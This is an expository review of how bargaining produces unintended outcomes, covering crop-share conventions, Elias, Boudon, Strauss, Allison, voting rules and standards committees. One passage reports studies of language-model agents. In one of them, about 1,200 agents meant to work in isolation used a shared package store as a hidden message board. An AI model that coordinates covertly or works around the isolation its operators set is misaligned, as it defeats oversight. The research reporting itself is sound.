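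The shares varied little. In the north of the state, 95% of tenants kept half of the crop. In the south, 54% kept two-thirds, 31% kept three-fifths and 14% kept half. Soil in the south is worse on average, which could partly explain why tenants there kept more. But within a single county, the best farms could be nearly twice as productive as the worst and still have the same share. On soil of the same quality, southern tenants typically kept two-thirds of the crop and northern tenants kept half. Competition for tenants doesn't explain the difference either, because wages were lower in the south.

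Other lease terms partly made up for a standard share. Most tenants who kept two-thirds of the corn also paid more than half the cost of fertiliser, while nearly all who kept half the corn paid half. Young and Burke report that tenants' earnings after costs still varied with their share of the crop.

This geography resembles the results of some simulations. Weisbuch describes work by Poza and colleagues (2011), who had the agents from Axtell and colleagues' model bargain only with their neighbours on a grid. In some runs, different conventions took hold in different areas.

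The leases are good evidence that a convention can override differences between individual bargains, even among well-informed people with money at stake. They are weaker evidence of how the convention began. Young and Burke argue that people are drawn to simple fractions because these avoid a long argument with someone they will have to work with, and half was also the most common share in their data from West Bengal. Illinois farmers may have arrived at half because it was an obvious number, not because of an accident in some early bargain. The state's agricultural advisory service had collected the Illinois data so that it could advise farmers better, and advice based on what other farmers do would also help to keep the usual shares in place.

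### Conventions among AI agents

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, ran a similar experiment with groups of 24 to 200 language model agents. Paired agents each picked a name from a list and earned a reward if their choices matched. Whole groups settled on a single name, even though agents remembered only their own recent rounds. Groups could favour a particular name even when individual agents showed no preference, and a committed minority could get a group to switch. Any name served everyone equally well, so the experiment shows how conventions form but doesn't test how they divide gains between agents.

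The agents in *SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026) had conflicting interests. Five coding agents each had to rebuild a program without seeing its source code, and all needed the same computer to run anything. Each had its own task, usually a 25-minute deadline and 1,000 credits. Before each turn on the computer, the agents announced bids, could exchange private messages, and then voted on who should go first and for how long. The instructions told them to decide mainly by the bids. A session lasted for up to four tasks, and the researchers analysed more than 1,500 records from eight models.

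The agents added their own rules. In one session, an agent proposed breaking ties by task number, lowest first, because every agent could apply that rule without further discussion. Another agent later cited it as "the board's established tie-break". Agents also agreed to take turns, repaid favours and sometimes gave up a better place to keep an earlier promise. The table shows the percentage of negotiating rounds in a single task in which some of these behaviours appeared.

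| Behaviour | Opus 5 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K2.6 | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaying or promising favours | 19 | 13 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Forming coalitions | 14 | 10 | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| Protecting a reputation | 30 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Making new rules | 19 | 7 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Letting the shortest job go first | 44 | 32 | 26 | 41 | 29 |

The first three models are recent and powerful, while the other two are older or cheaper. All five used familiar scheduling rules, such as letting the shortest job go first, but only the first three regularly built relationships. Three language models classified the rounds, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

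The tie-break doesn't quite fit the idea of a norm nobody chose, because one agent chose it openly and gave reasons. Agents in the older simulations can't propose anything, so a convention has to build up from many separate demands, whereas agents that can talk need only one suggestion and another agent to repeat it. The unintended part is the combined effect of the agents' promises and precedents, which partly replaced the operator's auction even though neither the operator nor any single agent had designed that result. It's also hard to say how much the agents invented, since language models learn from human writing that is full of queues, favours and turn-taking.

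Early success also didn't always lead to lasting advantage. When one GLM-5.3 agent started with 500 extra credits, it got the first turn in 45% of rounds while it still had most of its money. Once it had less than a third left, it got the first turn in only 11%, below the 20% expected from equal chances. Many of the relationships were fragile, and some ended in bidding wars. Kumar and colleagues suggest that their design contributed to this fragility, because the reports agents wrote after each task encouraged them to drop any strategy that had not finished the job. They have not yet established whether the agents' rules helped the group as a whole. Some rules clearly hurt individuals, as when a coalition gave a turn to a partner over an outsider with a similar claim.

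Kumar and colleagues also cite a case outside the laboratory, which the evaluation group METR investigated. About 1,200 agents at OpenAI were supposed to work in isolation, but they used a shared store of software packages as a message board. They invented labels such as HOLD and VETO to manage shared files, and pressed one another to keep earlier commitments.

The clearest link to Young's theory is a test of memory. When GLM-5.3 agents could remember earlier rounds, favours appeared in 18% of rounds, coalitions in 27%, and loyalty to a coalition and concern for reputation in 6% each. All four disappeared when the agents' memory lasted only one round. All four depend on remembering what a particular partner did. The agents in Axtell and colleagues' model remember only a partner's colour and demand, so they could not owe a particular partner a favour.

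## The sociological view that negotiators are shaped by the relations they negotiate in

Some sociologists and political scientists think unintended results come largely from changes in the players, their aims and the rules during bargaining, so they distrust any theory that fixes these in advance. In Axtell and colleagues' simulations, agents learn what to demand, but they only ever want a larger share of the pie, and the same agents play by the same rules throughout. Real negotiations are seldom so stable, because delegates change their aims, newcomers join, and a group that keeps meeting may rewrite its own procedures.

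### Elias's games

The German sociologist Norbert Elias objected to picturing people as fully formed individuals who then enter into relations with one another. He preferred to start from a *figuration*, his term for a network of people who depend on each other and among whom the balance of power keeps shifting. In *Norbert Elias and Modern Sociology*, Dunning and Hughes (2013) explain the term with Elias's own comparison to a dance such as the tango, which can outlast any particular couple but cannot exist without dancers.

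In *What is Sociology?*, first published in German in 1970, Elias (2012) described a series of increasingly complicated imaginary games. The first is a contest without rules. Two tribes hunt on the same land, which can't feed both, and they raid each other's camps. Soon nobody could explain where one tribe sleeps or who keeps watch without mentioning the other tribe. The tribes are enemies, but they depend on each other as much as trading partners do, since each forces the other to act.

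Elias then considered a two-player game with rules. If A is much stronger than B, A can force particular moves on B and steer the game to roughly the result A planned. B still has some power, because A has to respond to B's moves. As their strengths even out, each player loses control over both the other and the course of the game. Elias argued that by the twelfth move, explaining what happens next requires looking at how all the earlier moves have intertwined, because neither player's plan or character is enough to explain it. Together, the players have created a position that neither designed and that limits what each can sensibly do.

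With more players, A's control depends largely on whether the weaker ones combine. A may beat each of several opponents in separate games, though every additional game strains A's resources. If the opponents join forces, A's control shrinks, unless they quarrel among themselves. When two teams of similar strength face each other, no player on either side can control the course of the game.

Elias gave no equations, but a simple calculation illustrates the pattern. Suppose the result of each game is an average of the players' aims, weighted by their strength, and that these aims vary independently and by the same amount from game to game. The share of the variation in results that comes from A's aims is then the square of A's strength divided by the sum of everyone's squared strengths. Players who act as one count as a single player with their combined strength.

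| A's opponents | Share due to A's aims |
|---|---|
| One player with a ninth of A's strength | 99% |
| One player as strong as A | 50% |
| Nine players with a ninth of A's strength each, acting separately | 90% |
| The same nine acting as one | 50% |
| Nine players as strong as A, acting separately | 10% |

This covers only part of Elias's claim, because an average always falls within the range of the players' aims, as the 48-byte cell did. In Elias's games, players also revise their plans in response to earlier moves. After enough moves, the result may fall outside the range of their original aims.

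Elias's last games have more than one level. As the number of players grows, each finds it harder to picture the whole game. The group may then break up, or it may leave the direct play to specialists such as ministers, party leaders or delegates. If everyone else is weak, these specialists can treat the game as their own, although each still has to watch rivals, allies and supporters at once. If the people below them gain strength, the specialists become spokesmen. A spokesman may then lose his own side's support by making a concession that would settle matters with a rival.

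Elias believed that rulers and ruled in industrial societies had come to depend on each other more evenly, because as work becomes more specialised, more groups can disrupt everyone else by withdrawing their services. Dunning and Hughes stress that "more evenly" does not mean "equally". If Elias was right, a society that shares power more widely will also have more outcomes that nobody planned.

Elias compared modern people to millions of walkers whose hands and feet are chained together by invisible ties, in a passage quoted in *The Structure of Development* (van Benthem van den Bergh, 1971). The walkers want to go in different directions, and "No one is in charge." Van Benthem van den Bergh's own example was the American intervention in Vietnam. He thought even the most powerful governments understood too little about how their actions would combine with those of other governments.

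### Power that comes from earlier dealings

Most bargaining models give each party some power at the start, such as a veto or a better alternative. Elias wrote, "Power is not an amulet possessed by one person and not by another". He meant that power belongs to a relationship and depends on how much each side needs the other. Even a baby has power over its parents as long as they value the baby.

Elias and John Scotson looked for the sources of such power around 1960 in a Leicester suburb they called Winston Parva. Dunning and Hughes report that its two groups of working-class residents were alike in income, occupation and education. The only difference was that the families in one group had lived there for two or three generations, while those in the other had arrived recently and were strangers even to each other. The established residents kept the offices in local organisations for their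 own group and looked down on the newcomers. They could do this because they knew each other well enough to act together.

Who got more came to depend on a label, as it did with Axtell and colleagues' dark and light agents. The simulated colours gave neither side any real advantage, whereas long acquaintance let the older residents organise in a way the newcomers couldn't. Past dealings can therefore change the parties' strength as well as their expectations. But Elias and Scotson studied only one suburb, and length of residence may have been correlated with other differences they didn't measure.

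The conference on doping in sport that the International Olympic Committee (IOC) convened in Lausanne in 1999 shows how quickly power can shift when parties gain the ability to act together. *The Establishment of the World Anti-Doping Agency* applies Elias's game models to the episode and describes how the IOC tried to manage the process to reinforce its position as the world's leading anti-doping organisation. Instead, according to *Legitimacy and Field Configuring Events*, governments vetoed the Olympic agency that the IOC had proposed and forced the IOC to give up part of its control. The result was the World Anti-Doping Agency. By inviting powerful governments to the same place, the IOC had given them an unusual opportunity to challenge it as a single opponent instead of separately.

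Merton would have asked what the IOC's leaders failed to know or chose to ignore, while Elias would have looked at the alliance that their invitation made possible. *Theorising unintended consequences of anti-doping policy* considers both approaches and their implications for policy. The outcome at Lausanne defeated the IOC's plan, but several governments had come intending to keep the new agency out of the IOC's control, so it is not a pure case of a result that nobody wanted.

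Elias also hoped that sociologists would eventually help people gain more control over such processes. Dunne (2009) found this contradictory, since Elias described history as largely blind. Dunning and Hughes answer that control is a matter of degree and depends on how unevenly power is distributed. Louis XIV and Hitler had enormous influence over events, although many of the consequences surprised them. This answer removes the contradiction but makes the theory harder to refute, because a plan's success can count as evidence that power was uneven and its failure as evidence that it was not.

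In a passage in *Elias on figurational sociology* (2016), Elias went further and argued that when the plans of thousands or millions of people interlock, the process has a structure that individuals' ideas and actions cannot explain. That seems too strong, because in the simulated society whose agents never learned to share, individual rules and a record of past encounters were enough to explain a pattern that no agent had chosen.

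### Boudon's perverse effects

The French sociologist Raymond Boudon agreed that society regularly produces results nobody intended, but he explained them through individuals and their reasons. He called such a result a *perverse effect*. Favre's *Nécessaire mais non suffisante* (1980) defines it as an unintended and unforeseen effect that arises when many people's individual actions combine.

In one of Boudon's models, better opportunities can leave more people disappointed. Suppose 20 people can each pay £1 to enter a competition for prizes of £5, with equal chances of winning. With *n* prizes and *k* entrants, the average winnings are 5*n*/*k* pounds. People keep entering until the average falls to the £1 stake or all 20 have entered.

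| Prizes | Entrants | Losers | Entrants' total gain after stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | £0 |
| 2 | 10 | 8 | £0 |
| 4 | 20 | 16 | £0 |
| 5 | 20 | 15 | £5 |
| 10 | 20 | 10 | £30 |

Raising the number of prizes from one to four quadruples the number of losers, and the entrants as a group are no richer, because the extra stakes offset the extra prizes. Further prizes reduce the number of losers only once everyone has entered. Boudon used similar reasoning to explain why people may become more dissatisfied as a society offers them more chances to rise.

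The model also suggests that if a standards committee decides to adopt more of the proposals it receives, more firms might have theirs rejected. Because each firm's chance of success would improve, more firms would pay engineers and lawyers to draft proposals. The firms might foresee this result, so the effect is unintended but need not be unforeseen, and Favre's definition is narrower than the model requires.

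Unlike Elias's games, Boudon's competition makes a testable quantitative prediction. Three laboratory experiments gave mixed results. When opportunities increased, the share of frustrated losers stayed the same or rose only slightly, but frustration increased on a broader measure that counted all the comparisons people made with each other. In theory, the predicted rise in frustration is also much weaker if people care about falling behind others as well as about their own winnings.

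Favre considered the study of perverse effects necessary but not sufficient for explaining political and social life. The competition illustrates one limit of this approach, since it starts with a fixed stake, a fixed prize and a known set of possible entrants, all of which people in a real organisation might bargain over.

### Strauss's hospitals

In *The Hospital and Its Negotiated Order*, the American sociologist Anselm Strauss and colleagues (1963) described how people bargained in a private psychiatric hospital in Chicago. The researchers had expected clear rules and lines of authority. But hardly anyone knew all the rules, and staff invoked, stretched or ignored the ones they did know to suit their aims. After a crisis they might draw up a rule, forget it, and draw it up again after the next crisis. Everyone agreed that the hospital should send patients home in better health, but they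 disagreed about how to do it. Some psychiatrists relied on drugs and physical treatments, others on psychotherapy, and others on the social life of the ward.

Hospital staff worked together by making small bargains. For example, a psychiatrist might want a disruptive patient to stay on a quiet ward, while the head nurse worried about the other patients. She might agree to keep the patient for another week in return for the psychiatrist's promise to move him if things didn't improve. Most such arrangements had a time limit, stated or understood, after which the parties would renew, revise or drop them. Patients also bargained over privileges and treatment.

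Strauss and colleagues described the hospital's order on any day as its formal rules plus all the agreements in force that day. Each bargain slightly changed the conditions for the next. If a nurse granted a doctor an exception for a patient and the patient settled down, the doctor could cite the case when asking for another exception, and the nurse might become more willing to grant it. Over several months, the kind of patient a ward accepted could change without anyone deciding that it should.

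This goes further than Dziuda and Loeper's endogenous status quo, because the procedure for changing policy is fixed in their model. In the hospital, earlier bargains also affected who had a say, which subjects were open to discussion and what counted as keeping a promise.

Critics thought that Strauss had made organisations look far more open to negotiation than they are. In *A Review of the Current State of Negotiated Order Theory* (1977), Robert Day and JoAnne Day argued that research in this tradition concentrated on everyday dealings and neglected the larger distribution of power. The head nurse and the psychiatrist could bargain about one patient, but neither could bargain away the law that let only doctors prescribe, or the way Americans paid for hospital care. Such arrangements settle many matters before anyone starts bargaining. Political scientists such as Jack Knight and Paul Pierson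 have since made power central to their accounts of institutions.

Strauss replied in *Negotiations* (1978). He denied that everything is negotiable and said that people also get things done by force, persuasion and manipulation. To bring in the larger setting, he distinguished two kinds of context. The *structural context* consists of broad conditions such as the medical profession and the market for health care. The *negotiation context* consists of the conditions that directly affect a particular negotiation. These include how many people take part and whom they represent, the balance of power between them, what each has at stake, who can watch, whether they will meet again, and what they can do if they stop negotiating. Bargains can change the negotiation context fairly quickly but usually take much longer to change the structural context.

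The reply addresses the charge that Strauss had no place for power, and it allowed him to compare hospitals with cases as distant as the founding of the Benelux economic union. It is less successful at explaining where power comes from. Strauss could record that the doctors had more power and trace how this affected a bargain on the ward, but explaining why they had it would still require studying licensing laws and medical fees, as his critics had said.

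### Allison and the missile crisis

Governments also contain people with different jobs and different views of the same problem. The political scientist Graham Allison based a theory of foreign policy on this in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1969) and developed it in *Essence of Decision* (1971). He observed that people usually explain a state's actions as if one person had chosen them, and he proposed two alternatives. In the first, government action is the product of large organisations following their routines. In the second, officials bargain with each other, and the government may end up doing something that none of them would have chosen alone. Allison called the outcome of this bargaining a *resultant*, a term from physics for the combined effect of forces that pull in different directions.

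Allison's evidence came from October 1962, when American officials discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. On 4 October, an intelligence committee had agreed to send a U-2 spy plane over the western end of the island. The flight did not happen until 14 October, partly because the CIA and the Air Force disagreed over whose pilots should fly it. Neither agency wanted to give the Soviets ten more days to prepare the missiles, so the delay was a small but clear unintended result of bargaining.

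President Kennedy then gathered a group of advisers, later known as ExComm, to choose a response. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to bomb Cuba, and at first Kennedy leaned the same way. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, Attorney General Robert Kennedy and the speechwriter Theodore Sorensen came to support a naval blockade. Allison thought it mattered that the president trusted these three men more than most. He also stressed that Air Force officers would not promise that an air strike could destroy every missile. They were relying on an existing plan for a very large attack, and civilian officials who studied the question later in the crisis concluded that a smaller strike could probably have worked. In Allison's account, Kennedy chose the blockade partly because of who supported it and partly because he had poor information about the air strike.

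Stephen Krasner made the most influential criticism of Allison's theory in *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (1972). A president appoints the senior officials, decides which of them to consult and can overrule them. Krasner argued that Allison had therefore mistaken the president's own choices for the results of a struggle among subordinates. He added that the theory lets elected leaders escape responsibility, because voters can't hold anyone to account for a resultant.

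Evidence that became public decades later, including Kennedy's secret recordings of many of the meetings, supports Krasner's view of how the crisis ended. On 27 October, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev publicly demanded that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. Most of ExComm opposed such an exchange, but Kennedy thought it would be hard to justify a war over those missiles. That evening he met a smaller group and sent his brother to tell the Soviet ambassador privately that the United States would remove them. Most of ExComm did not know about this assurance, so it was hardly the resultant of bargaining among its members.

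The advisers' positions were also hard to predict from their jobs, as McNamara's support for the blockade shows. Allison's account is more convincing about the stages before the final choice. The dispute over pilots affected when the president learned of the missiles, and the Air Force's plan affected which responses seemed possible. Although Kennedy could overrule his advisers, his choice was limited to options that someone had told him would work.

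### What a fixed game leaves out

Several of the formal models allow the parties' tastes to change. In Dziuda and Loeper's model, outside events change them from one period to the next, and the negotiation has no effect on them. Elias, by contrast, thought that the balance of power shapes what people want. As Dunning and Hughes describe his argument, groups living close to subsistence care mainly about their earnings, but as they become stronger and better off, they resent their lower status more and begin to demand respect as well. For example, an employer who grants a generous pay rise hoping to avoid disputes for a year may find that the union now wants a say in how the factory is run.

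When negotiators' preferences change, it is harder to say whether an outcome is unwanted. A delegation may resist a technical standard, lose, invest heavily in equipment that follows it, and defend the standard ten years later. Whether the standard counts as unwanted then depends on which year's preferences one uses. The formal models avoid this difficulty by assuming that a party's underlying values stay the same or by specifying in advance how they will vary.

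Most of the models also have a fixed set of players. The IOC lost control in Lausanne because its conference created a new coalition. The committee that agreed on the 48-byte cell lost control more gradually, to the companies in the ATM Forum. A modeller could include the newcomers, but would first have to decide who they would be, and in both cases that depended on the earlier negotiations.

Negotiating at several tables has proved easier to formalise. Robert Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics*, treated a treaty as a game on two levels, in which negotiators must reach a deal abroad that their own side will ratify at home. A country that would ratify fewer deals is less likely to reach an agreement, but is likely to get better terms if it does. This turns part of Elias's picture into a testable prediction, but to make it Putnam had to take each country's domestic groups and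 their preferences largely as given.

The richer accounts of bargaining rarely yield predictions as definite as Riker and Brams's. Their paradox depends on three quantities, so a researcher who measured them could predict whether a round of vote trading should leave everyone worse off. An observer can use Strauss's list of conditions to decide what to look for, but usually not to predict which way each condition will push the result. Jonathan Bendor and Thomas Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, criticized the bureaucratic theory for containing so many elements that its implications were hard to work out.

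Elias's central claim, that planned results become rarer as power evens out and the number of players grows, could be tested. A fair test would need a measure of each party's strength that did not depend on who won, a record of what each party wanted at the start, and a sample of negotiations chosen without regard to how they ended. Lausanne attracted attention because the IOC's plan failed so publicly, and sociologists would have written much less about a conference that went as its organisers intended.

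## Does requiring wider agreement prevent bad outcomes?

Two of the accounts give opposite advice on how many members of a committee should have to agree before it can act.

When a deal harms people outside it, the remedy is to give everyone a veto. In the six-motion committee of Alice, Ben and Clara, a unanimity rule would have prevented all three trades, because every motion left the member outside the deal 3 points worse off. In the township of 100 farmers, nobody would have voted for the package of smoother surfaces, but the township could still have repaired its roads, because everyone would have gained from a single package of all 20 repairs.

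When fear of the next negotiation leads to a bad outcome, vetoes cause that fear. Party B refused the emergency programme because A could later block its repeal. If either party could have ended the programme alone, B would have accepted it and both would have gained.

### Who gains when everyone has a veto

Under unanimity, a motion passes only if every member votes for it. Members outside a deal vote for a motion only if they like it, so any motion the deal passes benefits them too. Charroin and Vanberg (2024), in *Logrolling affects the relative performance of alternative q-majority rules*, credit this point to Uslaner and Davis, who found a paradox under unanimity as well, but with the incentives reversed. Trades that would be good for everyone are not in any individual's interest, and the member who doesn't trade benefits.

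Suppose Alice, Ben and Clara vote on three motions. Each motion takes 2 points from a different member and gives the other two 3 points each. Under unanimity, each member can block the motion that hurts them.

| Who gives up their veto | Alice | Ben | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben and Clara | +6 | +1 | +1 |
| All three | +4 | +4 | +4 |

Alice gains more from a deal between Ben and Clara than they do, and each member would likewise prefer that the other two make a deal without them. If all three wait, every motion fails. The members then trade too little, which is the opposite of Riker and Brams's paradox, where they trade too much. Majority rule would avoid the problem because each motion would pass two to one without any trading. A single vote on all three motions would also avoid it, because a member who refused would get nothing.

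Uslaner and Davis expected legislators to learn to escape the paradox when trading could help everyone. Their evidence for this learning was thin. In a survey they cited, 68% of 22 new members of the US House of Representatives and 81% of 21 longer-serving members said they would trade votes, a gap of two or three people. They also thought that the difficulty of reaching a decision, which grows with the size of the body, was a more serious problem under unanimity than under majority rule.

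### From three projects to eighteen

Without trading, majority rule has a large advantage over unanimity. Suppose each of three members is equally likely to gain or lose 1 point from a project. Under unanimity, the project passes only when everyone gains, which happens one time in eight, so each member gains 1/8 of a point on average. Under majority rule, it also passes when two members gain and one loses. This happens three times in eight and yields an average of 1/3 of a point per member, which adds another 1/8. Majority rule is therefore worth twice as much as unanimity. Charroin and Vanberg show that it is worth six times as much with five members and 70 times as much with nine.

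They use the following example to show how trading can reverse the ranking.

| Project | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4 | −4 | +2 | −6 |
| B | +5 | −2 | −1 | +2 |
| C | −4 | +4 | +3 | +3 |

If everyone votes sincerely, majority rule passes only C, for a total of 3 points, and unanimity passes nothing. But under majority rule, members 1 and 3 can agree to pass A and B as well. Each gains 1 point from the deal and member 2 loses 6, so the committee's total falls to −1. Under unanimity, all three can agree to pass B and C, which gives them 1, 2 and 2 points respectively.

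To find out how typical this is, Charroin and Vanberg simulated committees of three and five members with between 3 and 18 projects. For each combination, they generated 10,000 tables of payoffs, drawing each payoff uniformly at random between −2 and 2. Members took turns proposing deals covering up to six projects. Each chose the deal that brought the largest immediate gain and ignored its effect on members outside it. The table shows some of the average payoffs, as multiples of the payoff under unanimity without trading.

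| Members | Projects | Majority rule | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Any number, no trading | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.84 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 18 | 1.52 | 1.87 |
| 5 | Any number, no trading | 6 | 1 |
| 5 | 9 | 3.75 | 3.73 |
| 5 | 18 | 2.98 | 4.84 |

Unanimity did better than majority rule with nine or more projects in committees of three, and with 12 or more in committees of five. Only six project counts were tested, so the true thresholds may be slightly lower. More projects mean more possible deals. Under unanimity, each extra deal leaves outsiders no worse off, but under majority rule it may harm them more than it benefits the traders.

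Even with 18 projects, unanimity with trading did worse than majority rule without trading. A committee that could enforce a ban on trading would do better to keep majority rule. The simulation is also biased toward unanimity in one respect, because the simulated members find the available deals and keep their promises without spending any time or effort.

### Deals that people did not make

Charroin and Vanberg then ran an experiment with 144 participants at Heidelberg University. Groups of three voted on three projects in each of 18 rounds, and half the participants used each rule. Everyone could see everyone else's payoffs and had three minutes to chat and vote. Promises were not binding, and the groups changed after every round.

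Majority rule did less damage than the model predicted. Of the projects with a negative total, 36% passed, compared with a predicted 67%. Participants made about 45% of the predicted deals that would have raised the group's total, but only 22% of those that would have lowered it.

Participants may have passed up the harmful deals mainly because the traders stood to gain less from them. Deals that were better for the group also tended to be better for the traders, and once Charroin and Vanberg controlled for the traders' gain, the effect of the group's gain almost disappeared. They think reluctance to hurt the outsider may be part of the explanation, but their statistics give this only limited support.

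Distrust also prevented deals. In one unanimity game, a good outcome required two members to vote against their own immediate interests. In one role 67% of people did so, and in the other 58%, but both members did so only half the time. Participants complained in the chat about betrayals, but those who broke their promises faced no consequences because the groups never met again. Regular meetings would make promises easier to keep, but under majority rule they would also help harmful deals.

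Unanimity sometimes required more cooperation than groups could manage. They completed 74% of the predicted deals that needed two members to vote insincerely, but only 55% of those that needed all three. No project passed in 24% of unanimity rounds. Groups reached the highest possible total more often under majority rule, but unanimity more often led to an outcome that was Pareto optimal and left nobody worse off than if no project had passed.

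With only three projects, majority rule does better in the simulation, so the experiment does not test whether unanimity does better when committees decide on more projects. Charroin and Vanberg also describe an earlier experiment by Lehmann-Waffenschmidt and Reina (2003), in which three people had to agree on one of 28 numbers, each worth different amounts to different members. Groups made some poor choices under majority rule but found optimal ones under unanimity, even in a more complex version of the game.

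### Why each added consent counts twice

The projects in these studies never come up again. In their 2011 draft, Dziuda and Loeper extended their model of lasting policies and changing tastes from two parties to committees of any size and reached the opposite conclusion about vetoes.

Members can be ordered by how much spending they want. Under simple majority rule, the member in the middle decides whether spending rises and whether it falls. That member can always get a policy reversed later, so they don't need to protect the current policy for future bargaining and they vote honestly. If a change needs more votes, one member decides whether spending can rise and another decides whether it can fall. Policy then changes only when both want it to.

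Requiring wider agreement gives decisions to members whose preferences are further apart, so they disagree more often. Because they expect more disagreement, each also defends a favourable starting point more stubbornly, which causes further disagreement.

For example, suppose nine members have average tastes for high spending that run from 0.4 down to −0.4 in steps of 0.1. As before, the same standard normal shock shifts everyone's taste each period, and δ is 0.95. Solving Dziuda and Loeper's equations for the least biased equilibrium gives these results for the two deciding members.

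| Votes needed for a change | Preferences conflict | Votes conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 0% |
| 6 | 8% | 9% |
| 7 | 16% | 19% |
| 8 | 24% | 34% |
| 9 | 31% | Almost 100% |

Raising the requirement from eight votes to nine adds only seven percentage points of real disagreement. But it makes the members at the two ends hold out whatever the circumstances, so policy practically never changes.

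Dziuda and Loeper also found that a rule demanding wider agreement in only one direction can backfire. The US Congress can reduce the deficit by a simple majority, but needs 60% of the votes for some measures that increase it. Legislators who expect to want a deficit in a future recession therefore have a reason to oppose reducing it now. In a numerical example with three members, a majority can adopt the protected policy, but only a unanimous vote can abandon it. Under ordinary majority rule, the unprotected policy would be in force 69% of the time. The protection would reduce this to 55% if members voted honestly. But members who look ahead resist adopting a policy they could hardly ever leave, so the unprotected policy, which the rule was meant to discourage, is in force 99.96% of the time. In their 2018 article, Dziuda and Loeper concluded that earlier research had underestimated how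 much checks and balances slow change.

Dziuda and Loeper also proved that if members' average tastes are spread symmetrically and one shock moves them all, total welfare falls as the required majority rises. Buchanan and Tullock worried about the opposite problem, that small majorities approve wasteful projects at everyone's expense. Dziuda and Loeper attribute the difference to the kind of decision. Research on vote trading concerns separate projects such as local roads, while theirs concerns continuing policies such as pensions, which account for more than half of the US federal budget. The committees in their model vote on only one issue, so members have nothing to trade, and Charroin and Vanberg's committees are never bound by an earlier decision. We therefore can't tell from either model which problem is larger in a legislature that has both.

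### Scharpf's joint-decision trap

Fritz Scharpf had reached a similar view of vetoes from the history of real institutions. In *The Joint-Decision Trap* (1988), he argued that the case for unanimity depends on what happens if talks fail. When governments first consider a joint policy, failure leaves each of them free to act alone, so none will sign unless it expects to gain. Once the policy exists and is very hard to leave, failure keeps it in force, so one satisfied member can preserve it however poorly it suits new conditions.

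Scharpf's main European example was the Common Agricultural Policy. France had productive farms and wanted to sell food to Germany, while German farmers wanted to keep their high prices. The two governments agreed to open the market and guarantee minimum prices close to German levels, with the European Community buying whatever farmers could not sell. Farmers responded by producing huge surpluses. Subsidies rose from just over 6 billion ECU (the Community's accounting currency) in 1976 to 16.5 billion in 1984, yet small farmers in poor regions remained poor. According to Scharpf, everyone had greatly underestimated the cost, and by the time the German government understood it, any change needed unanimous consent. The members agreed to a partial reform in 1984, when the money was running out and Britain was threatening to leave.

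Scharpf found the same pattern in Germany, where the federal government and the states (*Länder*) ran some programmes jointly. Regional aid went mainly to areas with little industry. After 1974, a recession hit older industrial regions harder than many of the areas receiving aid, but those areas would not give up any of it, so the federal government had to pay for extra programmes. The *Länder* often insisted on near-unanimity even where the law allowed majority decisions, because each expected to be in the minority at some point.

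An outdated policy of this kind may still be Pareto optimal, since abolishing it would hurt the member that wants to keep it. The others might gain enough to compensate that member. Scharpf argued that compensation often fails in practice, either because nobody can put a price on the loss, as with national sovereignty, or because the size of the loss is too uncertain.

Scharpf's cases show that unanimity can preserve bad policies, but he did not compare them with similar institutions under majority rule. He also acknowledged that Germany had supported high farm prices from the beginning, for reasons unrelated to the voting rule. Some small European countries did very well with near-unanimous decisions, which he attributed to a shared sense of vulnerability. He thought unanimity causes harm when each party bargains for its own advantage, and that parties can escape the trap by putting a common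 goal first. He considered that attitude hard to create and easy to lose. His theory excludes one-off decisions and groups that members can easily leave.

In *The Joint‐Decision Trap Revisited* (2006), Scharpf judged his original analysis basically valid but simplified. It had covered only policies that governments negotiate, and he thought it needed a matching account of policy made by the European Central Bank and the European Court of Justice. These institutions can act without the governments' agreement, which weakens the protection a veto offers. If most governments dislike the court's interpretation of a treaty, they can amend the treaty only by unanimous vote, so a single government that likes the ruling can keep it in place.

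### When business came to the internet's standards

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the internet's standards by consensus, and between 1993 and 2003 it became slower at producing them. In *Standard Setting Committees*, Simcoe (2012) built a model of consensus decisions and tested it with data on the IETF's committees and their proposals. He linked the slowdown to conflicts over who would benefit from each standard, which grew as the internet became a business. A firm has good reason to hold out for a standard that matches a product it has already started to develop, or that relies on a patent it owns.

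Some delay is worthwhile, because a longer process can lead to a better standard. Farrell and Simcoe (2011), in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, studied this trade-off in committees whose members can't pay each other or split the difference the way the delegates did with the 48-byte cell. Each side waits for the other to give up, which economists call a *war of attrition*. If the side with the better proposal is willing to wait longer, the delay helps the committee select that proposal.

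Suppose two firms each have a proposal. Each would gain between $0 and $6 million if its proposal won, in proportion to the proposal's quality, with every amount equally likely. Neither firm knows how much the other would gain, and each month of delay costs each firm $100,000. In the standard equilibrium, the better proposal always wins, after an average of ten months. The table compares this outcome with tossing a coin on the first day, assuming a proposal is worth up to $12 million to users.

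| Average result | Waiting | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| Winning firm's gain | $4 million | $3 million |
| Both firms' cost of delay | $2 million | $0 |
| Users' benefit | $8 million | $6 million |
| Total | $10 million | $9 million |

Waiting is better than a coin toss by $1 million if the delay costs users nothing. But if the firms' possible gains double while the value to users stays the same, the average delay also doubles, to 20 months. The winning firm then gains $8 million on average, and the two firms spend $4 million on waiting. Adding the $8 million value to users brings the net total to $12 million. A coin toss gives the same total, so it is the better choice if the delay costs users anything.

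Farrell and Simcoe found that which method is better depends on the circumstances. They also considered letting a neutral person, such as a committee chair, break a deadlock without knowing which proposal is better. This could limit the delay, though firms might then wait for the chair's decision instead of conceding.

Simcoe's results are good evidence that a consensus process slows down as the commercial stakes rise. They can't show whether majority voting would have been better, because the IETF worked by consensus throughout the period. A majority vote might have produced standards sooner, but firms that lost the vote could have ignored them, and a compatibility standard is of little use unless people adopt it.

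### Where an extra veto helps

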